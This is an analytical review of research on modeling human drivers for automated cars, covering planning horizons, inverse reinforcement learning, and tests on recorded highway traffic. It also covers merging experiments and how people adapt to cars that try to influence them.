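Workload can reduce how much drivers scan the road, even when it comes from a task that doesn't require their eyes, such as mental arithmetic or conversation. Drivers who scan less may still plan just as far ahead, but with older information, which would make their predictions worse.

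Experienced drivers scan more broadly than novices, and Lappi suggests that part of the difference may be in how far up the road they look. The limited evidence on racing drivers suggests they keep their gaze steady on a point very far up the track and take in the rest with peripheral vision. Experience may also improve drivers' predictions. Odhams and Cole found some evidence that a simpler model of the car fitted an inexperienced driver's steering better. An analyst who assumed this driver understood the car perfectly could mistake poor predictions for a short horizon.

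### Assumed and measured horizons

The table compares assumed horizons with measured lookahead times. It includes the 0.8-second driver preview assumed in *Shared lateral control with on-line adaptation of the automation degree* (2020), a design for a system that steers together with the driver.

| Model or measurement | Basis | Steps | Step length (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadigh's follower, as later replicated | Assumed | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
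| Fisac and colleagues, detailed planner (plus terminal value) | Assumed | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Fisac and colleagues, game | Assumed | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Khakpour and colleagues, tight encounters | Assumed | 50 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Siebinga and colleagues, merging | Assumed | 120 | 0.05 | 6 |
| Schumann and colleagues, avoiding crashes | Assumed | 30 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Mainprice and colleagues, reaching | Assumed | 100 | About 0.01 | About 1 |
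| Dragan, grasping | Assumed | 1 | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| *Shared lateral control with on-line adaptation of the automation degree*, preview | Assumed | – | – | 0.8 |
| Nash and Cole, steering cost | Assumed | Unlimited | – | Unlimited |
| Aim point for steering | Measured | – | – | 0.25–0.75 |
| Farthest road point used for steering | Measured | – | – | About 0.9 |
| Preview that improves joystick tracking | Measured | – | – | Up to 0.6 or 1.15 |
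| Guiding fixations | Measured | – | – | 1–2 |
| Glances at the start of a bend | Measured | – | – | 3.32 on average |

A preview of 0.8 seconds is well supported for keeping to a lane. A half-second horizon is close to the measured aim points but leaves out some of the road that drivers use. Nothing in the table supports half a second as a limit on how far ahead people negotiate. The 5- and 6-second horizons are more plausible for merging, but the data don't determine their exact length, and Siebinga and colleagues' model is robust to changes in the horizon.

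One fixed horizon is unlikely to describe a driver who is steering, following a truck and thinking about overtaking it. To steer, the driver mostly needs the next second of road. Slowing from 25 to 15 m/s for a bend takes 4 seconds at a gentle 2.5 m/s², and overtaking can take longer. A half-second horizon is too short for either maneuver. A 6-second horizon is long enough, but a model that plans all of it in full detail assumes that the driver predicts every vehicle's exact movements 6 seconds ahead.

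Siebinga and colleagues distinguish tactical driving behavior, such as whether to change lanes, from operational behavior, such as how large a gap to leave. A model could give each its own horizon, or add a terminal value to a short window, as the two-level planner does. Either would fit the evidence better than a single cut-off, but the analyst would have to estimate more from the same recordings.

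A single horizon is still reasonable for a narrow task such as lane keeping, but it is riskier when an analyst fits one reward to a whole highway recording. Most of the recording will be lane keeping, so the best-fitting horizon could easily be near 1 second, and a driver who overtakes would again appear to dislike trucks.

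## Tests of the models on recorded traffic

A model with an implausible horizon might still predict drivers well enough to be useful. Researchers can test this by fitting the model to a recorded drive, putting the simulated driver into the same traffic, and comparing its behavior with the real driver's. Sadigh's experiments couldn't show this because people drove in a simulator with an overhead view. Siebinga and colleagues point out that such simulators lack much of what drivers respond to on real roads, including a sense of risk, the feel of the car's motion and the looming of vehicles ahead. In 2021 they therefore tested a replica of Sadigh's driver model on real highway traffic.

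### A replica of Sadigh's driver on German highways

The recordings come from HighD, a dataset of traffic filmed by drones at six places on German highways. The drivers didn't know anyone was filming, so they had no reason to drive differently. Each vehicle stays in view for about 14 seconds on average.

Siebinga and colleagues extracted all 5,581 lane changes to the left from 57 of the 60 recordings. They excluded lane changes to the right because German drivers must return to the right lane when it is free, and the model's reward does not represent that rule. The reward keeps Sadigh's features for speed, lane keeping, staying on the road and avoiding other vehicles. The recorded drivers' preferred speeds are unknown, so Siebinga and colleagues used the highest speed each vehicle reached while in view.

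They fitted separate weights to each lane change using Levine and Koltun's local approximation. The horizon was 0.2 seconds (5 frames at 25 frames per second), so a typical recording yielded about 70 pieces.

The fitting failed for 2,302 of the 5,581 lane changes, or 41%. In these cases, the optimizer moved toward a weight that rewarded drivers for deviating from their preferred speed, which made the determinant in Levine and Koltun's formula negative. Siebinga and colleagues suggest that the highest recorded speed may be a poor estimate of the preferred speed, or that they should have constrained the weight to be a penalty. For example, a driver who is stuck behind a truck for 10 seconds and then speeds up has spent most of the recording well below that highest speed, and a model with a 0.2-second window can't represent waiting for an opening.

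The other 3,279 simulated drivers then drove through the scenes they had learned from.

| What the simulated driver did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lanes | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Hit another vehicle | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the vehicle ahead | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

All of the real drivers changed lanes without crashing or leaving the road. If failed fits count as failures of the method, it reproduced the maneuver in only 24% of the 5,581 cases. The table slightly understates how often simulated drivers changed lanes, because it counts those that changed lanes and also hit something only as collisions.

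The test otherwise favored the models. The simulated drivers were given the exact future path of every nearby vehicle and were tested on the same scenes used to fit them, so bad predictions of other vehicles and unfamiliar situations can't explain the results. The researchers also tried several shapes for the lane and collision features on the first 15 examples and kept one that produced the most acceptable maneuvers.

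Even the simulated drivers that changed lanes correctly did so later than real drivers. When real drivers crossed the line, their average time gap (the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by their own speed) was 1.05 seconds, compared with 0.85 seconds for the simulated drivers. At the average highway speed of 29.7 m/s, these gaps are about 31 and 25 meters.

The difference in time to collision was larger. The inverse of this time, which rises with danger and avoids infinite values when the gap isn't closing, averaged 0.19 per second for people and 0.47 per second for the model. These averages are equivalent to times to collision of about 5.3 and 2.1 seconds. Both differences were highly significant across 1,076 pairs, but small compared with the variation between lane changes.

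Most of the simulated drivers that stayed in their lane kept closing in on the vehicle ahead and then tailgated it, whereas human drivers drift back and forth around a comfortable gap.

### Why the simulated drivers crashed

Siebinga and colleagues watched a random selection of the simulated drives and found two main causes of the failures, but they don't report how many each one accounts for.

Overtaking often brings no benefit within the model's 0.2-second planning window. Some drivers moved into a slow, crowded left lane to get past a truck farther ahead. Within the window, that move brings a driver closer to other vehicles and gains nothing, so no choice of weights can make it the best plan.

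Suppose a driver at 30 m/s is 70 meters behind a truck doing 23 m/s. The driver can hold this speed for about 7 seconds before the gap shrinks to 20 meters, so even a planner that looks 5 seconds ahead would predict no loss of speed. However, it would predict that the gap shrinks by 35 meters, compared with only 1.4 meters for a planner that looks 0.2 seconds ahead. If the reward penalizes closeness, changing lanes now would noticeably improve the predicted reward over the longer window, but would barely change it over the shorter one until the truck is near. This would also explain why the simulated drivers changed lanes so late.

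The second cause is the collision penalty, which depends on distance but not on whether the distance is shrinking. Suppose the same driver moves left into a space 20 meters behind a car that is pulling away. The model penalizes this as heavily as being 20 meters behind the truck and closing at 7 m/s, so it can fit this choice only if the penalty has a low weight.

Even with this low weight, learned from a safe lane change, the simulated driver doesn't change lanes, because moving left still brings it closer to the cars there. Since the model now barely penalizes being close to other vehicles, the driver stays in its lane and hits the truck. Siebinga and colleagues note that with hand-picked weights, the same flawed penalty would only have made the model change lanes at the wrong time.

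They recommend building the feature on time to collision instead. In the example, the time to collision with the truck would be 2.9 seconds, while the car pulling away would pose no threat. A heavy penalty on short times to collision would then be compatible with the lane change.

They attribute the low weights to the distance-based feature. The short window may also contribute, but they didn't vary it, so they can't separate the two effects.

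### How much of this is due to the horizon

The replica uses the same number of steps as Sadigh's planner, but each step is shorter than the planner's usual step, so it looks 0.2 seconds ahead instead of 0.5. A car at the average speed travels about 6 meters in 0.2 seconds.

In that time, the planner could choose only among almost identical futures. The test capped sideways acceleration at 1.63 m/s², so a simulated driver going straight could move at most 3 centimeters toward the next lane within its window. The hardest braking allowed, 6.63 m/s², would shorten the distance traveled by 13 centimeters.

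Siebinga and colleagues acknowledge that the horizon is very short. They kept 5 steps to follow the earlier work and keep the fitting manageable, used the data's frame rate for simplicity, and left longer horizons to future work. A simple follow-up would be to space the steps further apart. Five steps taken from every fifth frame would cover 1 second, and five steps of 1 second each would cover a whole lane change, though coarsely. The main problem would be the horizon if the share of correct maneuvers rose sharply, and the features if it barely changed.

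The study also has problems unrelated to the horizon. During fitting, the model assumed that drivers control their speed directly, but during testing, the simulated drivers controlled their acceleration. A driver who can drop from 30 to 20 m/s in a single frame never needs to brake early, while one who has to brake at 6.63 m/s² needs 1.5 seconds to slow by that much. Weights that suit the first driver could easily make the second one crash. The test also allowed forward acceleration of up to 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity, because that was the highest value in the dataset.

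The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, so they couldn't react when the simulated driver did something the real driver hadn't. If the simulated driver stayed in a lane the real driver had left, a car coming up from behind wouldn't have braked. Some of the 875 collisions may have happened this way.

Each simulated driver also learned from a single lane change. Siebinga and colleagues expect more data to help only slightly, because they think the problem lies in the features. Their argument is convincing for overtaking that brings no benefit within the window, since no weights would work there, but less so for the low collision weights. A recording of the same driver keeping well back from a truck for a minute would be evidence for a higher weight.

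This is strong evidence against one combination of reward function, fitting method and 0.2-second window. It doesn't show that a half-second window would fail in the same way, and we can infer little from it about how far ahead people look. A planner with the same short window might have changed lanes if its reward had included a terminal value or a term for reaching the left lane.

The study did not test a car that uses this model, so it does not show that such a car would drive badly. Siebinga and colleagues say that a controller may be able to tolerate some wrong predictions. Others would be dangerous, such as when a car speeds up because the model predicts that a driver will stay in the next lane, and the driver moves over. The model's small safety margins would cause the opposite problem, making the car too timid because drivers would seem more aggressive than they are.

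### Choosing among whole maneuvers

Models with longer windows have produced results that look better. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) used a 5-second horizon, or 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. Its data came from NGSIM, a set of American traffic recordings that includes a stretch of US Highway 101. The positions in NGSIM are less precise than those in HighD, and the researchers had to smooth them first.

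Huang and colleagues model a driver who considers about 30 complete trajectories and chooses among them by noisy rationality. Each trajectory is a smooth curve that ends in the current lane or the one to the left or right, at a speed within 5 m/s of the current one, so the options include lane changes. Levine and Koltun's method compares the recorded path only with small variations on it, and Huang and colleagues doubt that this assumption suits real drivers.

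The reward includes speed, comfort, the time gaps in front and behind, collisions, and the braking that the driver forces on others. Huang and colleagues fixed the collision weight at −10 because the model predicted better with that weight than with a learned one. Fixing the weight also rules out the low collision weights that made the replica of Sadigh's driver crash.

The test used 100 vehicles, half of which changed lanes at some point. For each vehicle, the weights were fitted to 35 five-second pieces of its drive and tested on 15 others. The score was the distance between the vehicle's actual position after 5 seconds and the nearest of the three most probable trajectories.

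| Model | Average error after 5 seconds (m) |
|---|---|
| Separate reward for each driver | 2.07 |
| One reward for all drivers | 2.68 |
| Standard traffic-simulation rules | 4.50 |
| Constant velocity | 4.99 |

The learned rewards roughly halve the error, but the comparison favors them because it uses the closest of their three predictions, while the other two models make only one each. Neighboring candidates in the same lane end 2.5 meters apart, since a car that smoothly gains 1 m/s over 5 seconds averages 0.5 m/s more. If a driver ends up 5 meters beyond the constant-velocity prediction, the closest of three predictions centered on it and spaced 2.5 meters apart would be off by only 2.5 meters.

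The test pieces also aren't really new to the model. Each vehicle was on the road for 50 to 70 seconds, so its 50 pieces of 5 seconds must overlap. For a vehicle in view for a minute, a new piece starts about every 1.1 seconds, so a test piece can share almost 4 of its 5 seconds with a training piece. This overlap probably inflates the results for the personal rewards most.

Like the replica of Sadigh's driver, the model used the other vehicles' recorded future motion, except where those vehicles had to react to the driver. When Huang and colleagues replaced the recordings with forecasts, the error rose from 2.07 to 2.32 meters with personal rewards and from 2.68 to 2.72 meters with the shared reward. Personal rewards still gave the lower error, but a real car, which must rely on forecasts, would benefit less from them than the table suggests.

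Position error is also a poor measure of how well a model predicts lane changes. A lane on this highway is 3.66 meters wide, so missing a lane change adds only about that much to the error. Most vehicles spend most of a minute in one lane, so a model could miss nearly every lane change and still have a low average error. Siebinga and colleagues make a similar point about crashes, since a simulated car that drifts sideways into its neighbor may be only a meter or two from the real path. Huang and colleagues show examples in which the model gave the driver's actual choice a probability of 75% or 88%, but they don't report how often it picked the right lane overall.

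The result shows that a reward model with a 5-second window can predict ordinary highway driving better than simple rules do. It doesn't show that the longer window is the reason, because the model also differs from the replica in its features, its fixed collision weight, its use of whole maneuvers and its data. The model is also much slower. It took about 30 seconds to generate and score the candidates for one prediction, although the researchers didn't run them in parallel to save time.

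#### Whether drivers expect others to react

One of the comparisons bears on whether to model drivers as followers or as players in a game. In the main version, the driver expects other vehicles to brake if the driver's own plan requires it. Huang and colleagues also tested a version where the other vehicles keep to their recorded paths whatever the driver does, which is close to how a follower sees them.

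The second version fitted the training data slightly better, but its test error was 4% higher with personal rewards and 18% higher with a shared reward. Their explanation is that if nobody else can brake, many trajectories that people choose appear to end in a crash. The driver behind has to react here, so the result mainly concerns people who cut in. It doesn't show whether the person being cut off also tries to influence the other driver. The result agrees with the test at intersections by Khakpour and colleagues, in which a game predicted somewhat better than a model whose drivers expect no reaction.

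### Adding the other driver's inconvenience

A reward can also include what the driver's behavior costs other people. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues define a courtesy cost:

courtesy cost = max(0, other driver's cost − other driver's cost in the alternative)

The driver minimizes their own cost plus λ times the courtesy cost, where λ sets how courteous they are. Unlike social value orientation, the courtesy cost does not reward the driver for making the other driver better off than in the alternative.

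Suppose a driver can cut in closely at a cost of 1 to themselves or wait for a larger gap at a cost of 3. The driver in the other lane has a cost of 2 if undisturbed, 6 after the close merge and 3 after the wider one. The courtesy costs are therefore 4 and 1. With λ = 0, the merging driver cuts in closely, because 1 is less than 3. With λ = 1, the totals are 5 and 4, so the driver waits.

What counts as courteous depends on the alternative used for comparison. Sun and colleagues try three: the first driver isn't there, does everything possible to help, or carries on as before. In one simulation, a person wants to turn right in front of an automated car coming from the left. If the alternative is that the car carries on, the person would have had to wait anyway, so the car can go first without being discourteous. Under either of the other alternatives, a courteous car slows down and lets the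 person go.

To see whether people are courteous in this sense, the researchers learned two cost functions, one with the courtesy term and one without, from 100 left lane changes on Interstate 80, another NGSIM site. They tested both on 53 other lane changes. The version with courtesy produced paths that were significantly closer to the real ones on average, and it left more room for the driver behind. They show both results in charts but don't give the size of the improvement. Their simulations use a horizon of 10 steps of 0.1 seconds (1 second), but they don't state the horizon for this test.

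Both versions include a feature for distance to the target lane, so the model is given the driver's goal of moving left. Even a very short window would therefore favor starting the lane change. The test measures how well the model predicts the way people change lanes, whereas the HighD study also tested predictions of whether they would change lanes.

Learned weights can change greatly when a term is added to the cost function. When Sun and colleagues added the courtesy term, the weight on keeping to the speed limit fell by a factor of about 100 relative to the weight on reaching the target lane, and the weight on smooth acceleration rose by a similar factor. The same 100 lane changes seem to come from drivers who care a great deal about speed under the first cost function, and about comfort under the second. The second cost function predicts better, but its weights still may not reliably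 describe what the drivers wanted.

A driver who leaves room for the car behind may be trying to avoid being hit from behind rather than being courteous. The selfish version of the model has no feature for how hard that car would need to brake.

Huang and colleagues found a similar benefit from penalizing the braking that a driver forces on others. Removing this feature raised the test error from 2.07 to 2.20 meters with personal rewards and from 2.68 to 3.41 meters with a shared reward. Their reward already included the time gap to the vehicle behind, so self-protection is a less likely explanation, though still possible.

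The three tests differ too much for their scores to be ranked.

| Test | Horizon | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica of Sadigh's driver, HighD | 5 steps of 0.04 s (0.2 s) | Share of lane changes reproduced | 40.2% of successful fits |
| Choice among whole maneuvers, US 101 | 50 steps of 0.1 s (5 s) | Position error after 5 s, best of three guesses | 2.07 m |
| Courtesy term, Interstate 80 | Not stated | Average distance from the real path | Significantly closer with courtesy |

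The best reward function may also depend on the scene. In *Analyzing the Suitability of Cost Functions* (2020), Naumann, Sun and two others compared cost functions learned by IRL and, according to Siebinga and colleagues, found substantial differences in which functions suit which driving scenarios. A reward that works for lane changes on a highway therefore needs a new test before anyone uses it at a roundabout. It also needs one for changes to the right on the same highway, which the replica's reward couldn't explain at all.

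### Planning models and learned predictors

A car doesn't have to assume that drivers maximize anything. It could use a neural network trained to predict what drivers do next, with no reward and no planning horizon for the driver. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, compared this approach with a model of Sadigh's type. (HRI stands for human-robot interaction.)

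In the simulated task, an automated car drives in the middle of three lanes, and two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes. A human driver is behind, in the middle or left lane. The car does best by merging left in front of the driver, who will make room. If it predicts that the driver won't make room, it waits and loses time.

The experiments compared several ways for the car to learn. In one, the car infers the driver's reward by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and plans its actions by computing the driver's best response to them. In another, a network with three layers of 128 units predicts the driver's next actions from both vehicles' recent movements and the car's own plan. In a third, the car has no model of the driver and learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The human driver in every case was a simulation that planned 5 steps ahead.

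When its assumptions were correct, the reward model needed the least data and could learn everything it needed from recordings made beforehand. This is expected, because the simulated driver was built to match the model exactly, including its features and its access to the car's plan.

The network learned from recordings of the driver near a car that followed various set paths. When the car uses the network to plan, it gets into situations that the recordings don't cover, and the predictions it relies on there are less accurate. In the worst case, the error grows with the square of the horizon, so going from 5 steps to 50 could multiply it by 100. This is a reason to keep the car's planning window short, whatever the driver's horizon is.

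Collecting new data while the car drove wasn't enough to solve this in these tests, although it should have been. A car that never tries to merge in front of the driver collects no data showing that the driver would make room. The network learned the task only when the researchers added data from a car that already drove optimally. Engineers don't have such a car in practice, though Swamy and colleagues suggest that recordings of people merging in front of each other might serve the same purpose.

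#### When the planning model is wrong

Swamy and colleagues also changed the simulated driver so that it violated the reward model's assumptions. The reward model was still surprisingly useful, and it worked better than the network in a new situation. This was partly luck, because its predictions were no more accurate than the network's but its errors happened to suit the car's short planning window.

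A worse prediction can lead to a better decision. Suppose a car can merge safely if the driver slows by at least 1 m/s, and the driver would slow by 1.5 m/s. A reward model predicts 3 m/s and a network predicts 0.9 m/s. The network's prediction is much closer, but it makes the car wait unnecessarily, while the reward model's prediction makes the car merge. If the driver would have slowed by only 0.5 m/s, the network would have been right to make the car wait, and the reward model would have caused an unsafe merge.

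How often a wrong prediction is harmless depends on the task. In an earlier version of the study, the car came up behind the driver and had to get the driver to move out of its lane. Nearly every wrong prediction still had the driver moving over, so it led to the right plan anyway. The researchers designed the merging task to make the prediction matter more. Wrong predictions may also have been harmless in Sadigh's experiments on influencing drivers.

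This makes it harder to say what the 40% on German highways would mean for a car. Siebinga and colleagues measured how accurately the model predicted real drivers but not how useful its predictions were. Swamy and colleagues measured usefulness, but only with simulated drivers, and they caution that real people may depart from the model in other ways. No amount of data would correct the error in the features that made the replica crash, and a reward model with that kind of error might lose its advantage over a network.

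#### Using both

*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes a planner that generates candidate plans for the car, uses a learned model to predict how other drivers would respond to each one, and scores the results with a cost function learned by IRL. Because the learned model predicts the other drivers, the cost function has to explain only how a person would drive the car itself.

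Plans chosen with the learned cost function were much closer to human driving than plans chosen with weights an expert had set by hand. Two IRL methods did about equally well. This supports learning the weights from data. Every version used the same predictor, so the comparison doesn't show whether a network predicts other drivers better than a planning model would.

The division avoids one difficulty with horizons. A planning model with a window shorter than 7 seconds can't predict that a driver will move left because of a truck 7 seconds ahead, unless the reward makes up for it. A network needs only enough examples of drivers moving left when there is a truck ahead, however far ahead they were thinking. But if nobody in the recordings nudged toward the line to see what another driver would do, the network has no examples of how drivers respond to a car that does.

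## Whether people yield to the car as predicted, and for how long

A planner like Sadigh's relies on drivers to make room when the car nudges into their lane. Researchers can test whether drivers do this only with people who can react to the car as it moves.

The planner also assumes that drivers know the car's plan, although they see only how the car has moved so far. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) present a general model in which people observe a robot's past actions. To turn it into the leader-follower model, they have to let the person also observe the robot's next H actions, where H is the horizon in steps. The leader-follower model can therefore predict that a driver will brake before the car starts to cut in, when a real driver would brake afterward or not at all.

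### Conditioning on a plan and carrying it out

Networks trained on recorded traffic can have the same flaw. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues give a network a possible future path for the car, and the network predicts how other road users will move given that path. In *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) argue that relying on such predictions is risky for a planner.

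Suppose a dataset contains 100 encounters in which a human driver nudged toward a gap. The driver behind slowed in 60 of them, and the merging driver went ahead in 54 of those. In the other 40 the driver behind held their speed, and the merging driver went ahead in only 2. The driver behind had therefore slowed in 54 of the 56 completed merges, or 96%. A network that conditions on a completed merge will predict that drivers nearly always slow. But if an automated car merges regardless of what the driver behind does, only 60% of drivers will have slowed beforehand. The merging drivers in the recordings were responding to the driver behind, but conditioning on the merge makes it look as if the driver behind was responding to them.

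An intervention means carrying out a plan regardless of what others do. A driver can then respond to what the car has already done but not to what it will do later.

In a simulation by Tang and colleagues, a person and an automated car are each 15 meters from the point where their paths cross. The person is driving at 8 m/s and the car at 5 m/s, so the person would normally go first. But the car accelerates at 5 m/s² until it reaches 10 m/s, and it follows this plan for 2 seconds (10 steps of 0.2 seconds) whatever the person does. At each step, the simulated person yields only if the car is due to arrive first. When the researchers conditioned on the car's plan, the prediction was that the person always yields and the vehicles never collide. When they simulated the plan as an intervention, the person sometimes didn't yield, or yielded but began braking much later, and the vehicles could collide.

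By a rough calculation, a person who holds 8 m/s is due to reach the crossing before the car for the first 0.75 seconds, which is why they brake late. By the end of that time, they are 9 meters from the crossing and have to brake at 3.6 m/s² to stop in time. If they had known the plan from the start, they could have braked at 2.1 m/s².

Tang and colleagues then looked for the flaw in Trajectron++, an existing prediction network, using a public driving dataset and a 6-second horizon. They split the car's future path into three 2-second parts and measured how much each part improved the predictions for other road users' first 2 seconds. The second and third parts supplied about 39% of the total improvement in average position error, though they should have supplied none, because nobody can react to a movement that hasn't happened yet. When the researchers blocked the input that summarized the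 whole path, the later parts contributed almost nothing.

The flawed network also looked better on one standard test, which scores how much probability a network assigns to what people did. Knowing the car's path improved the flawed network's score by 13%, compared with 5% for the corrected network. A benchmark based on that score would favor the network that overstates the car's influence.

It's unclear how much this matters on the road. The later parts of the path reduced the average position error by only about a centimeter, probably because most recorded traffic involves little interaction. Tang and colleagues also didn't test either network with live drivers.

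Even the corrected network could overstate the car's influence. People may nudge only when the driver behind looks willing to let them in, and recordings of positions and speeds don't show how willing the driver looked. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) points out that making a prediction depend on an action doesn't by itself show how the world would respond to an action nobody chose.

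### When two people merge

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, studied which driver yields when nobody has assigned the roles of leader and follower. Nine pairs of people approached a merge point on a collision course. Each pair drove 11 combinations of starting position and speed, repeating each combination 10 times.

Who went first depended mostly on position and speed. In 5 of the 11 combinations of the two, the same driver went first in every trial that didn't end in a collision, whichever pair was driving. A sixth combination had one exception. In Siebinga and colleagues' fitted statistical model, a driver due to arrive 4 meters ahead at equal speed goes first 99% of the time, while one due to arrive level with the other driver but traveling 0.8 m/s faster goes first only 6% of the time. These figures leave aside a small difference between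 the left and right drivers.

When both drivers are due to arrive together, the faster one must start farther back, which helps explain why that driver yields. At speeds of 10.4 and 9.6 m/s, the slower driver is visibly ahead, by about 4 meters, when they take control.

A car that was clearly ahead and expected people to yield would therefore often be right, even if it modeled their rewards poorly. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that differences between drivers' rewards help predict who goes first only when neither driver has much of an advantage. They also advise caution about studies that call drivers rude for passing a merging car or courteous for letting it in, because the outcome may depend mainly on where the vehicles started.

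In most trials, both drivers acted as soon as they took control, so neither behaved as a pure follower. The one who would go first usually sped up while the other slowed down. Neither had yet seen the other change speed, so Siebinga and colleagues infer that the two already shared an idea of who should go first. According to their fitted model, the vehicles were off the collision course after about 1.6 seconds when neither driver had an advantage, and after 0.6 seconds when the driver who went first was due to arrive 4 meters ahead.

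Each pair merged 110 times and may have learned each other's habits, so strangers on a highway might not coordinate as well. Real roads also have rules about who goes first.

The two drivers didn't always contribute equally. In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) had language models drive both vehicles in the same task, planning 4 seconds ahead (20 steps of 0.2 seconds) and replanning every second. With OpenAI's o3, both drivers changed speed substantially in 94.5% of trials, which Mohammad and colleagues describe as inconsistent with the human data. Like people, o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to go first when they were due to arrive ahead. With the standard prompt, neither model reproduced people's tendency to yield when they were the faster driver.

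### A car that plans for both drivers

If both drivers help to resolve a merge, an automated car might do better by planning for the other driver's goal as well as its own. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a simulation. The researchers recruited 21 people and kept the 19 with a driving license. Participants used a keyboard to drive on a two-lane road seen from above. Each started beside an automated car, and the two cars had to swap lanes within 100 or 200 meters. The researchers didn't tell participants that the other car was automated.

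The car searched for the pair of plans, one for each vehicle, that maximized

α × (car's reward) + (1 − α) × (person's reward)

where α is the car's selfishness. It looked 6 seconds ahead (6 steps of 1 second) and replanned every 0.2 seconds.

At α = 1, the car plans as if the person will do whatever is best for the car. Bansal and colleagues argue that Sadigh's method produces the same plans in this task. Apart from collisions, the car's reward doesn't depend on where the person goes, so the car plans its own fastest merge and leaves the person to adjust.

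People merged fastest at α = 0.6, significantly faster than at α = 1 (p < 0.05). The car merged at least as quickly at 0.4 and 0.6 as at 1. These times cover only successful merges, so the table also shows how often each driver ran out of road before merging.

| Selfishness α | Person failed to merge | Car failed to merge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 52.2% |
| 0.2 | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 0.4 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
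| 0.6 | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.8 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 6.7% |

Each setting had only about 54 trials, so the difference in results between α = 0.6 and α = 1 is only a few failures. The car did badly at α = 0 because it gave no weight to reaching its own lane, and it sometimes wandered between lanes. Participants rated this car the least considerate, although it planned entirely for their benefit.

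Surprisingly, a car can do better for itself by being less selfish. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the selfish car wrongly predicted that people would plan around its goal rather than their own, and so probably had to change its plan often. That explanation fits the results, but the study compared outcomes rather than the accuracy of the car's predictions.

### Influence that fades

Each participant in that study drove 18 trials, but the car's selfishness varied between trials, so the results can't show whether people's reactions to one kind of car changed with experience. Sagheb and colleagues tested this using a leader-follower planner.

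Forty-five people took part online, and ten drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each met the automated car 12 times on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout. They earned points for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. The car's reward rose as the person slowed down, and fell if the two collided. The car treated each encounter as a new game.

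Online participants watched the start of each encounter and then chose whether to yield or try to pass. On the highway and at the intersection, they passed significantly more often in the last encounter than in the first (p < 0.001). The change wasn't significant at the roundabout, where people rarely yielded, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. In all three settings in the simulator, people got significantly farther along the road in their last encounter than in their first. The car slowed them down at first, but they learned to anticipate it and get out of its way.

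People might simply have become better at driving in the simulator. To guard against this, the researchers had them practice without the automated car until they consistently reached expert-level scores. But practicing without another vehicle doesn't teach people to deal with one, and the study had no comparison car that wasn't trying to slow them down.

The experiment was also a hard test for the planner, because the car benefited from slowing people down, which conflicted with their incentive to make progress. A car that merged once and drove on would give people less reason to resist, so its influence might last longer.

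#### Modeling how people change

Sagheb and colleagues propose a model with two hidden quantities. One, z, is the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively. The other, φ, is the rule by which the person reacts to the car, such as "slow down if it merges". Both can change at each step:

new z = g_s(state, car's action, person's action, z, φ)

new φ = g_l(state, car's action, person's action, φ)

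The function g_s describes short-term reactions, and g_l describes long-term adaptation. Earlier methods leave φ fixed or omit it. If φ can change, the planner can predict that a driver who has slowed down for several merges will speed up to block the next one.

The car can observe positions and speeds but not z or φ, so it keeps a probability distribution over them and updates it based on what the person does. It chooses actions for their effect on both the current encounter and later ones. An exact solution is rarely practical, so the researchers used approximations.

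A drone study tested a simple approximation. The drone repeatedly crossed paths with people carrying blocks across a room, and its reward included a bonus for keeping them uncertain about its goals. In practice, it switched at random between yielding early and yielding only when someone was close. Eleven people met this drone 25 times and a leader-follower drone 25 times. The leader-follower drone spent significantly more time backing up to let people pass (p < 0.001). It also backed up more in the last eight encounters than in the first eight, but this difference wasn't significant (p = 0.09), so the study is only weak evidence that influence fades.

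The closer test of the full model used 20 people in the driving simulator. Each met three versions of the car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. One version used the leader-follower planner, another added random noise to that planner's actions, and the third used the new model. All three influenced people at the start, but only the third still did at the end. In both settings, people made significantly less progress across all encounters with the third car than with either of the others (p < 0.001). The third car also had fewer collisions at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy version on the highway.

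The noisy version's small random movements weren't enough to preserve the car's influence. Still, participants found the third car harder to predict than the other two and felt they had to change their own driving more. Its success may therefore depend partly on being hard to predict, which is a drawback in a car. The analysis also appears to treat the 600 encounters with each car in each setting as independent, although they came from the same 20 people, so the results are probably less certain than the p-values imply.

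### Why a horizon of seconds can't represent adaptation

Suppose the same automated car nudges toward a driver's lane every morning. Easing off costs the driver 1. Holding speed costs nothing if the car backs off, but it costs 4 in hard braking if the car keeps coming. The driver estimates the probability that it will keep coming as

(1 + times it kept coming) / (2 + times the driver held speed).

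The driver initially estimates a 1/2 chance that the car won't back off, so holding speed has an expected penalty of 2 and the driver eases off. On three mornings, the driver holds speed accidentally while distracted, and the car backs off each time. The estimate falls to 1/5 and the expected penalty to 0.8, so from then on the driver holds speed deliberately.

This driver never looks more than a few seconds ahead, but their belief about the car has changed. The follower model has no such belief, so it predicts the same response on the hundredth morning as on the first if the positions, speeds and plan are the same. Noisy rationality doesn't help, because the probability of yielding also stays the same. A longer horizon wouldn't help either if the model started afresh at each encounter. The model needs a memory of earlier encounters to represent this kind of adaptation.

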